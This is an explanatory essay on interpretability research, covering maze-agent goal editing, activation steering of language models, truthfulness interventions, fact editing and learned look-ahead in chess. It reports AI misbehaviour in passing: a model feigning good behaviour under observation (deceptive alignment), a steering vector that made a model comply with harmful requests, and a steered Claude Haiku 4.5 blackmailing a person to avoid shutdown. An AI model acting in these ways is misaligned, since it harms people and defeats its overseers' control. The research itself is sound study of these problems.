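Casper complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers picked convenient examples, studied toy problems and relied on a great deal of expert labour. He argued that the hardest part is coming up with the right hypothesis about how a network works, and that researchers avoided it by choosing tasks whose algorithms were easy to guess. As a test, he challenged researchers to recover the rules that two small networks had learned, without letting them choose the task. In an interview with Filan (2023), he also discussed a benchmark he had helped to develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a network. Casper thought studying networks' internals was important for finding hidden failures, including deception, but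 he did not think mechanistic interpretability was the only way to study them.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), which began as a response to Neel Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI. Segerie argued that, for almost any purpose, people could probably do better without interpretability. Researchers who wanted to know whether a model was deceptive, for example, would be more likely to find out by giving it carefully chosen prompts.

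Segerie was especially critical of the hope of listing all of a network's features and checking them for danger. A network with a feature for guns may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Dangerous behaviour such as hacking comes from many features working together, so in his view nobody could judge the features one at a time. He also thought an audit could not rely on catching a model while it planned a deception. He quoted Hubinger's warning that a model might behave well while people are watching because that is a good general strategy for gaining power, without having any plan to betray them later.

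Segerie also repeated Shah's objection to Olah's "mulligan". If an audit finds that a model is safe, its developers could have released it without the audit. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous, they will hold it back, but a less careful company may release a similar one. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, had added that developers who do not understand why the first model failed will probably get the same result when they train a second. An audit is therefore much more useful if it also explains the failure.

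Segerie thought microscope AI was unpromising because discovering new things usually requires experiments, and a model that takes no actions cannot run them. He pointed out that researchers who examined the chess program AlphaZero had found only concepts that people already knew. In a later review of his own post, he acknowledged an impressive counterexample from 2023, in which Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to skilled chess players. But he noted that AlphaZero is an agent, so this was not quite the microscope Olah had imagined.

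Segerie had little criticism of retargeting the search. He called it "a promising quest" because people would not have to reverse-engineer the whole model, and he was encouraged by a 2023 experiment on a network that solved mazes. But he doubted that steering vectors were much more than a new kind of prompting, or that they would work reliably against deception. In his later review, he said he had been overconfident about the first doubt.

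The replies differed on how good interpretability would have to be. Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's way of judging interpretability, arguing that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood it. He thought interpretability was the best hope for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that nobody could design safe systems without such an understanding. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

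Ryan Greenblatt thought mechanistic interpretability probably had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. Researchers would need to be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain about 90% of what training had put into it. He estimated that the full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He thought the curve-detector work had probably achieved well under 10% on the same measure, even though the researchers had chosen the neurons themselves. He was more hopeful about methods that start from a model's overall behaviour and do not try to explain every part.

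Shah, speaking for himself and not for Google DeepMind, saw the research mainly as a way to create new abilities that other safety methods could use, such as checking which topics a model was processing during a debate. He had become less excited about analysing circuits for simple algorithmic tasks by hand, and more interested in practical tasks like fixing a model's faults, because researchers would fail at them without understanding the model. In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar argument for practical tests.

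Abram Demski was considering interpretability work when he read Segerie's post, and said it mostly hadn't dissuaded him. He pointed out that the weakness of existing research was a reason to do better research. The work he had in mind was closest to retargeting, which he felt Segerie had barely criticised. Steiner, also replying to Segerie, described a difficulty with retargeting. Several parts of a network might each look like its model of human preferences and score equally well on a small set of labelled examples, yet behave differently in new situations. Choosing between them would require knowing how each one worked.

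## Did the 2023 maze experiments show that a network's goal can be found and changed?

The debate about retargeting an AI's search had gone on without experiments on trained networks until March 2023, when a team led by Alex Turner published one on a small maze-solving network. In the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had "algebraically modified the net's runtime goals" without retraining it. In October, a paper also titled *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the method worked. The team redirected the network, but they probably changed the location it registered for its target more than the goal it was pursuing.

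### The agent

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for their research on goal misgeneralisation. The network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze, and it receives a reward of 10 when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25 and contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. At each step the network receives a picture of the whole maze and gives a probability to each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps.

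The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across a picture and produces new grids, called channels, each showing where a certain pattern appears. A channel keeps the rough layout of the picture, so an activation near its top left depends mostly on the top left of the maze.

In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. After training, when the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. This is a clear example of goal misgeneralisation because the reward was correct, the agent still navigated new mazes competently, and anyone watching could see where it was going.

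In some mazes, though, the agent doesn't get the cheese and stops in a dead end well short of the corner. Turner's team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later accepted that the agent's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner". Going to the corner would not always have got the agent the cheese in training either, since the cheese could be anywhere in the region. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of the agent, with cheese regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

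### Predicting the agent's choice

The team first tested whether the layout of a maze predicted where the agent would go. They looked for mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. From 10,000 random mazes they kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. It predicted that the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when:

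- the cheese was close to the top-right corner in a straight line
- the cheese was few steps from the decision square
- the cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line.

The team was most interested in the effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse cannot walk through walls, so if it had simply learned to reach its reward quickly, only the number of steps should matter. They concluded that visual closeness to the cheese makes the mouse pursue it. But the effect is small. The statistical model was still right 81.7% of the time without that distance, compared with 75.9% without the distance from the cheese to the corner. When the team fitted the same model to 13 versions of the agent, the effect was zero in three and had the opposite sign in another.

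Mini and colleagues took the results as evidence that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The statistics are consistent with that, but also with a single rule that scores every route by these distances.

### The cheese channels

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive values moved with it. The team looked through the other channels and found ten more that tracked the cheese.

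To test whether these channels influenced the agent by carrying the cheese's location, the team replaced the activations in all eleven with those from another maze. If so, the agent should act as if its cheese had moved, unless the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, but they also seem to carry something else.

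The result was weaker when the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26% when the second maze's cheese could be anywhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Turner had expected a larger difference if the team's account was right, although a large change at the one square that matters may have little effect on an average over all squares.

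The team then used channel 55 to steer the agent. They picked a point in the maze and set the single activation at the matching position in the channel to +5.5, roughly nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese. The agent often went to the chosen point and ignored the real cheese.

For the October paper, the team removed the cheese and measured how strongly an edit drew the agent to each open square. They took the probability of every correct step on the direct route from the start, *p*₁ to *pₙ*, and calculated the geometric mean:

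path probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

In 13-by-13 mazes, the probability of a correct step averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. The share of journeys that succeed can be quite different, because an agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 has about a 1.3% chance of taking ten in a row, though it may still arrive after a few wrong moves. In the comments on the March post, one team member guessed that in the largest mazes the method would succeed about 50% of the time when the target was the top-left corner and 14% when it was the bottom-right.

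The edits steered the agent less reliably when the target was further from the path between the start and the top-right corner. They still made the agent more likely to reach distant squares, but it was less likely to reach those squares to begin with. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any edit did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found.

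### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Before they found the channels, the team had already made the agent ignore cheese with a steering vector. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start each time, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

*v* = *A*(with cheese) − *A*(without cheese)

They then added a multiple of this cheese vector to the activations at every later step:

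*A*′ = *A* + α*v*

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector. Suppose, for example, that the layer has only three activations. At the start they are (4, 1, 2) with cheese and (1, 1, 3) without it, so *v* is (3, 0, −1). Later, when the mouse has moved, the activations are (5, 2, 2). Subtracting *v* changes them to (2, 2, 3), and the network uses these to choose its next action. At the start square, the subtraction restores the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares there is no guarantee that it will have a sensible effect, so it was surprising that it worked.

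Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Random numbers of a similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector was not just disrupting the network. But adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

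Turner had failed to find any other useful vectors in January. Later that winter, a colleague argued that the team should have more than one if the method was really general. Turner described a top-right vector in a follow-up post, *Maze-solving agents* (2023). The vector was the difference between the network's activations in an ordinary maze and in a copy with a path all the way to the top-right corner. Adding it to the activations often drew the agent to that corner, even in mazes where it would otherwise have stopped short. A vector from one maze often worked in others, although one from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger one. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, but Turner could not explain why any of this worked.

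Neither vector could repair the agent's original fault, which was that it did not reliably pursue cheese. The useful changes would have been to strengthen its attraction to cheese or weaken its attraction to the corner, but those were the two changes that failed.

### How the team's predictions fared

The team wrote down many of their expectations in advance. They based these on shard theory, the idea that training gives a network several goals ("shards") that become active in different situations, instead of one fixed objective.

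| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the cheese matters as well as the number of steps | Correct for the main agent, but the effect was small and inconsistent across versions |
| The agent is less likely to choose cheese when the decision square is far from the corner | The first analysis showed the opposite, which later proved to be a statistical artefact |
| Turner's first idea for a top-right vector will work (30%) | It worked |
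| The cheese vector will work on at least 7 of the other 14 versions of the agent (80%) | It worked on nearly all of them, except that the 1-by-1 version never went out of its way for cheese |

Turner made no prediction about the most striking result, the edit to channel 55, because he was too eager to try it. The result for the other versions of the agent is the strongest of these results, because Turner had deliberately avoided looking at those versions beforehand. It shows that the cheese vector was not a quirk of one network, though all 15 networks had the same design and nearly the same task.

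### A goal or a belief?

A commenter on the March post asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might encode a belief about where the cheese is. For example, someone could divert the route planner from the discussion of Wentworth's proposal by changing its destination from the hospital to the airport, or by moving the hospital on its stored map. Either change would send it somewhere new, but after the second its goal would still be the hospital.

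Most of the evidence fits a change in the network's beliefs rather than its goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often produced exactly the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the maze. Grietzer suggested that it stopped the network from detecting cheese at a particular place. This would explain why the vector did not transfer to mazes with cheese elsewhere, and why adding it did nothing when the cheese was already visible. Another commenter pointed out that the same subtraction on the input picture would erase the cheese, and expected a similar effect at later layers until the network began to plan its moves.

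The edit to channel 55 seems to have changed the cheese's apparent location without changing whatever determines when the agent pursues it. The agent tended to ignore the new location when it was far from its usual path to the corner, much as it ignored real cheese far from the corner.

Grietzer answered that several channels track the cheese, but each seems to encourage the agent to pursue it under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42 affected behaviour in a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55. He therefore saw each channel as an input to a slightly different cheese-seeking computation. Another member of the team argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that are not motivations. On this view, the signal for the cheese's location is part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, so changing the signal changes the motivation.

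The commenter accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts, but thought the distinction still mattered for control. Nobody can reliably predict what a clever agent with complicated plans will do when given a false belief, so it would be hard to make such an agent pet every cat it met just by changing its beliefs about the world. Other parts of the agent, which the commenter called its values, might allow this kind of control. The team member agreed, and did not think retargeting the search would be very practical in an AI with general human-level abilities. The main attraction of the research was learning how training produces motivations.

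So the team had changed the network's goal only in the sense of changing where it headed. They had not shown that they could make it seek something other than cheese. The top-right vector is a better candidate for a change of goal, because it did not depend on the position of an object, and Mini and colleagues suggested that it raised the priority of going to the corner. But the team had made the vector by opening a path to the corner, so adding it may instead have made the network represent a path that was not there.

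### Later work on maze agents

In July 2023 another researcher examined the last convolutional layer of the same network to find out why the agent took wrong turns. In channel 121, high total activation meant roughly "go up". When the cheese was in the training region, a high total almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in about 95% of the mazes with a high total, but this usually took it away from the cheese. The researcher then set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the agent found the cheese in 52% of them instead of 40%. This came closer to repairing the agent than either steering vector had, but only in mazes chosen because going up was rarely useful. The same channel guided the agent towards both the cheese and the top-right corner, which suggests that the network had no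 separate "go to the corner" part to remove.

Other research looked at what agents learn when the target is ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues had trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) revisited this experiment with 5-by-5 mazes that had no dead ends, which cut the time to train an agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. An agent that moved at random usually reached a target before time ran out, but it took 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. Counting steps to measure skill matters for goal editing, because an edited agent can reach a new target by wandering.

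A master's student at the University of Cape Town later studied an agent with several targets in the game Heist, where it collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks, and then reaches a gem. The student expected each target to have its own channels, like the cheese channels, but the network used the same channels for all four objects, with activation levels that depended on the current target. Sparse autoencoders did not separate the targets either. The cheese channels may therefore have been a result of training an agent with only one thing to find.

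This agent was still easy to redirect. In a maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time without intervention. When the student added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time. It was hard to predict which number would lead to which object.

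This edit may also have changed the agent's belief rather than its goal, although it looks more like goal editing because the objects stayed where they were and the agent pursued a different one. Activations in this network normally rise as the agent collects keys, so adding to them may have made the agent act as if it already had the blue key. The student also warned that the edits pushed activations outside their normal range and so may not have worked through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose a target.

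Researchers can at least design experiments that distinguish these possibilities. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses a scene with a banana on the left, an apple on the right and an instruction to pick up the banana. The researchers try to redirect the robot's planned movement to the apple by separately changing what the model represents as the target object, where it sees that object, and its internal representation of the object's location. The maze experiments included no such comparison. But the robot's target comes from an instruction, so changing it is not the same as changing a goal the model acquired in training.

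### What the results did for confidence

The maze results made Turner's team more hopeful about much larger models. They conjectured that simple vector arithmetic could deeply change many properties that matter for alignment, such as niceness, without retraining. After seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that similar edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values. His estimate fell to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, then rose to 65% in March after further results and related work by others. The March post also described it as unlikely but possible that researchers could "subtract out the deception".

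The maze was an unusually favourable setting for finding and changing a network's goal. The agent's target was a visible object, and the network's channels preserved the layout of the maze, so the team could find the relevant activations by eye and set a new target by choosing a square. A goal such as honesty has no location that researchers could select in this way. The team also knew in advance which wrong goal to look for, and could check an edit by watching where the mouse went. Researchers studying a deceptive model might not know what goal it was pursuing, and an edit that changed the goal could look the same as one that only made it harder to detect.

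Even in the maze, editing one goal left the others in place. When Turner's team subtracted the cheese vector, the agent usually went to the top-right corner instead. In an agent with many goals, researchers would have to find every goal that mattered. The team had not found every part of the network that tracked a single piece of cheese.

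## Did steering language models show that their goals can be edited?

By May 2023, Turner and several colleagues had tried the vector arithmetic from the maze on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They could easily change what the model wrote about, but it was much harder to tell whether they had changed a goal, because GPT-2-XL only continues text and has no visible target like the mouse's cheese.

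### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called their method activation addition. It is the calculation behind the cheese vector, with prompts in place of mazes. The team ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the residual stream just before a chosen layer. They then added a multiple of the difference at the same layer, near the start of a new prompt:

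*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

Here *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the activations for the two prompts, *h* is the activations for the new prompt, and the coefficient *c* sets the strength of the effect. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no training.

In one example, the team subtracted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", multiplied the difference by 10, and added it to the model's activations at layer 24. Given "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to", the normal model continued with the Place de la Concorde in Paris, and the steered model with the Vatican. In two other samples, the steered model continued with Florence and New Orleans, so the vector did not precisely edit one fact.

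Steering had a strong effect on topics. With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank space, over 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. To look for side effects, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Steering lowered perplexity by about 12% on sentences about weddings and left it almost unchanged on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of every sentence lowered perplexity about as much on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the others. Steering is therefore not the same as adding the word to the prompt, although this test did not compare it with a well-written prompt.

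The method also failed in some cases. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the model hostile in the team's example, and a coefficient of 100 made its writing incoherent. The team built another vector from the prompts "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" and "I talk about people getting hurt", and tested it on a story about a rock hurtling towards a child. The normal model wrote that the rock hit the child in the head, while the steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about". The vector seems to have captured the phrase rather than an aversion to people getting hurt.

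Turner and colleagues speculated that activation addition changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities". Their experiments measured topics, sentiment and toxic language, which can all change without a change in the model's goals. Turner first called the technique "algebraic value editing", but dropped the name because nobody knew what a model's values were, an objection a commenter also raised. He did not know whether the technique made only superficial changes of style or switched a model's priorities on and off. Some readers were more excited, including one who called the work the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen and said it had lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 1%.

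### Steering towards the truth

Two other groups tried to steer models towards honesty in 2023. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on each attention head of Meta's LLaMA-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. The model's own answers were true far less often, which suggested that it contained information that its answers did not reflect. But this comparison makes the probe look better than it was, because it could have been right half the time by guessing.

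The researchers then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs each time the model produced a token:

new output = old output + *ασθ*

Here *θ* is the direction from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones, *σ* is how much activations normally vary along that direction, and *α* sets the strength (15 in the main experiment). They tested the method on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model can avoid every falsehood by answering "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative.

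| Method, on LLaMA-7B | True answers | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) on example answers | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Inference-time intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Examples in the prompt plus intervention | 53.5% | 51.4% |

The intervention clearly worked, but putting examples in the prompt worked better. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Without further adjustment, it also improved scores on three other sets of questions by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Stronger steering made the model decline to comment more often. Li and colleagues wrote that their method was nowhere near sufficient to ensure truthful answers, and that TruthfulQA covers only one aspect of truth.

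Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, claimed much more. They wanted to read and control concepts such as honesty without first explaining a network's neurons or circuits. They distinguished a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. To find a direction for honesty, they told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, recorded its activations as it made the same statements in each role, and extracted the main direction in which the two sets differed. This direction distinguished the two roles in new examples more than 90% of the time. Adding it to the activations made the model give true answers even when told to lie, and subtracting it made the model state falsehoods, such as that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

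Telling a 13-billion-parameter model to be truthful did not improve its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but steering it with a fixed vector raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%. A vector recalculated for each question, from prompts asking for a truthful and an untruthful answer, raised it to 54.0% but needed more than three times as much computation.

The direction may not have represented lying itself, because the team's lie detector, built from the same direction, also responded when the model merely discussed the consequences of a lie. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and the team acknowledged that it might not reliably detect intent. Steering could also have unexpected effects. A Llama 2 model that had refused 500 harmful requests complied with all of them when the researchers added a vector for happiness.

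Zou and colleagues wrote that they had demonstrated "traction" on inner alignment, particularly on deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goal. They argued that they could influence whether an AI lies. That ability would be useful, but their experiments could not show that steering would reveal or remove a hidden goal. The models they tested lied because of instructions, incentives or misconceptions in their training data, and none was hiding a goal of its own.

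### Finding a fact and changing it

A separate line of research edited a model's weights instead of its activations, and it tested an assumption behind goal editing, that finding where a network stores something shows where to change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

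1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every activation.
2. Add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the original activations and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts, noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Further tests suggested that this recovery depended mostly on MLPs in the middle layers.

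The team then changed facts with a method they called ROME. It treats a matrix of weights *W* in one MLP as a lookup table, in which a key *k* representing the subject retrieves a value *Wk* containing facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces the weights with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*

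Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using it minimises the effect on other stored values. ROME made the intended change in 99.8% of cases on a standard test. Meng and colleagues took their results to confirm that middle-layer MLPs store facts, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer succeeded in 99.6% of cases, so a successful edit alone was weak evidence about where facts are stored.

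In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each one at several layers. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

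These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers got similar results with other editing methods, models and sets of facts. When they designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing predicted success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

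People may be able to change something in a network, such as a goal, without knowing where the network stores it. But then a successful edit does not confirm that they have found the original goal, which might still influence the model in situations they have not tested. Hase and colleagues concluded that a better understanding of how a model works may not always show how best to change its behaviour.

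The steering experiments also showed that a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for steering. Li and colleagues found that the direction their probes used to detect truth steered the model less well than the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. Zou and colleagues tested directions for how pleasant a situation is, and the one that classified situations most accurately had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

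### When steering works

A vector from a single pair of prompts can easily capture irrelevant features of those prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues therefore averaged the differences in activations over many pairs of examples of a behaviour, and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. Averaging removes irrelevant differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that all the pairs share.

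Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that such shared differences, which they called spurious biases, can strongly affect how well steering works on each input. For example, if the honest answer is option A in most of the examples, the vector may partly mean "choose A" and could push the model towards lying when the honest answer is B. An average over many questions could hide these reversals. They also found that vectors often worked in new settings, but that for several concepts reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail. A vector was somewhat more likely to transfer if the model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because people most need a safety method to work when a model starts to behave differently.

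Researchers later tried to predict the failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the individual differences point in a similar direction to their average. For instance, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average, where 1 means the same direction. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with that average, so the vector represents neither example well. Steering also works better when activations with and without the behaviour form clearly separate groups. Developers can measure both properties before using a vector, which could help them discard bad ones.

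The effect of a direction also depends on what the rest of the network does with it. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Nicholas Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, described two directions that both seemed to represent green. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass, but only suppressing the second changed the answer, from green to red. The first fed into parts of the network that handle numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

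The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking directions. In each group, only one direction would steer the model on a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates, scoring it 0 if it put the right one first and 1 if it put it last. Random guessing would average 0.5. Using examples of text that activated each direction, Opus averaged 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding information about what each direction connected to improved the average to 0.381, and adding the words each direction promoted improved it to 0.355. So even in 2026, what a direction appeared to mean was a poor guide to what it would do.

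Steering has nonetheless remained useful as a research tool. For example, Anthropic used it to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For controlling models, however, ordinary prompting did better than steering on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues made the closest later attempt to change something like a model's character in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. An automated process uses the description to produce contrasting activations, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages.

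Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning accidentally introduced, or monitor activations along it to see whether a model's character is shifting. Another group made ten such vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and showed that adding vectors together could combine traits.

A trait is more like a goal than a topic is, because a trait can affect a model's behaviour in almost any conversation. But a trait does not determine what the model is trying to achieve. Two equally conscientious people can work for opposite causes, and making one of them less conscientious would only make that person pursue the same cause less carefully.

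### Evidence from longer tasks

None of these results shows that researchers replaced a language model's goal. A steering vector can make every sentence more cheerful or truthful without changing what an agent would work towards across a hundred steps. To show a change of goal, researchers would want to see the agent plan for the new target, find another way when blocked, and stop working towards the old one. They would also have to rule out a change in its beliefs, as in the maze.

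The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Zou and colleagues with MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records how much power a player gains and how immorally it acts. They trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, rather than using an ordinary steering vector. The adapters were trained to make the model's activations resemble those it would have if told to play a particular character, with separate adapters for a "power-averse and moral" character and a "power-seeking and immoral" one. Because this method involves training, it is not goal editing in the strict sense.

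Over 30 games, the adapters for a moral character lowered the power scores of two Llama 2 models by 5–6% and their immorality scores by 4–7%. The models played about as well or slightly better. The adapters for an immoral character had less consistent effects. They raised the smaller model's immorality score by about 10%, but left the larger model's power score almost unchanged (105.5, compared with 105.4).

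These scores at least come from whole games rather than single answers. But a model could get a slightly lower power score by avoiding the most ruthless option whenever it appeared, while still trying to win in the same way. The adapters imitate the effect of an instruction to play a character, so they may also have given the model a role without changing what it would pursue outside that role.

Goel and colleagues produced a more dramatic change in a single scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5, playing an AI assistant, learns that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair. It normally identifies the situation as a test and refuses to use blackmail. The researchers tried adding several directions that all seemed to represent desperation, and one made the model blackmail the person to avoid shutdown. The result shows that steering can change a consequential choice as well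 as a style of writing, but leaves unclear what changed inside the model. The direction may have strengthened a motive for self-preservation, made the model act out a desperate character, or stopped it from treating the scenario as a test.

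## Do trained networks contain a search process that could be given a new target?

Unlike steering, Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search can work only if the network plans by searching and keeps its target separate from the search process. Mini and colleagues called the maze network's goals "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", but their edits did not show that the network searched for a route. Starting in 2024, several teams looked for plans inside trained networks.

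Good evidence for Wentworth's assumption would have three parts:

1. The network represents future steps before it takes them.
2. Altering that representation changes the network's behaviour in a predictable way.
3. The same planning machinery works for a new target.

Researchers might read the plan "bridge, then airport" from the memory of the route planner in the discussion of Wentworth's proposal, then mark the bridge as closed and watch the planner take another road. Neither step would retarget the planner, because its destination would still be the airport.

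Being able to predict a model's future outputs from its internal activations is, on its own, weak evidence that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting like this takes no planning.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with separate code that searches possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search code. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that chooses a move in a single pass, and it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each one.

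The team wanted positions where rules of thumb would fail, so from 900,000 puzzles they kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only to a player who has foreseen the rook move.

For each puzzle, the team made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing its activations at one square with those from the changed board. Doing this in layer 10, at the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example), cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential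 square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

One attention head often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. Setting that single connection to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could also identify the later move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

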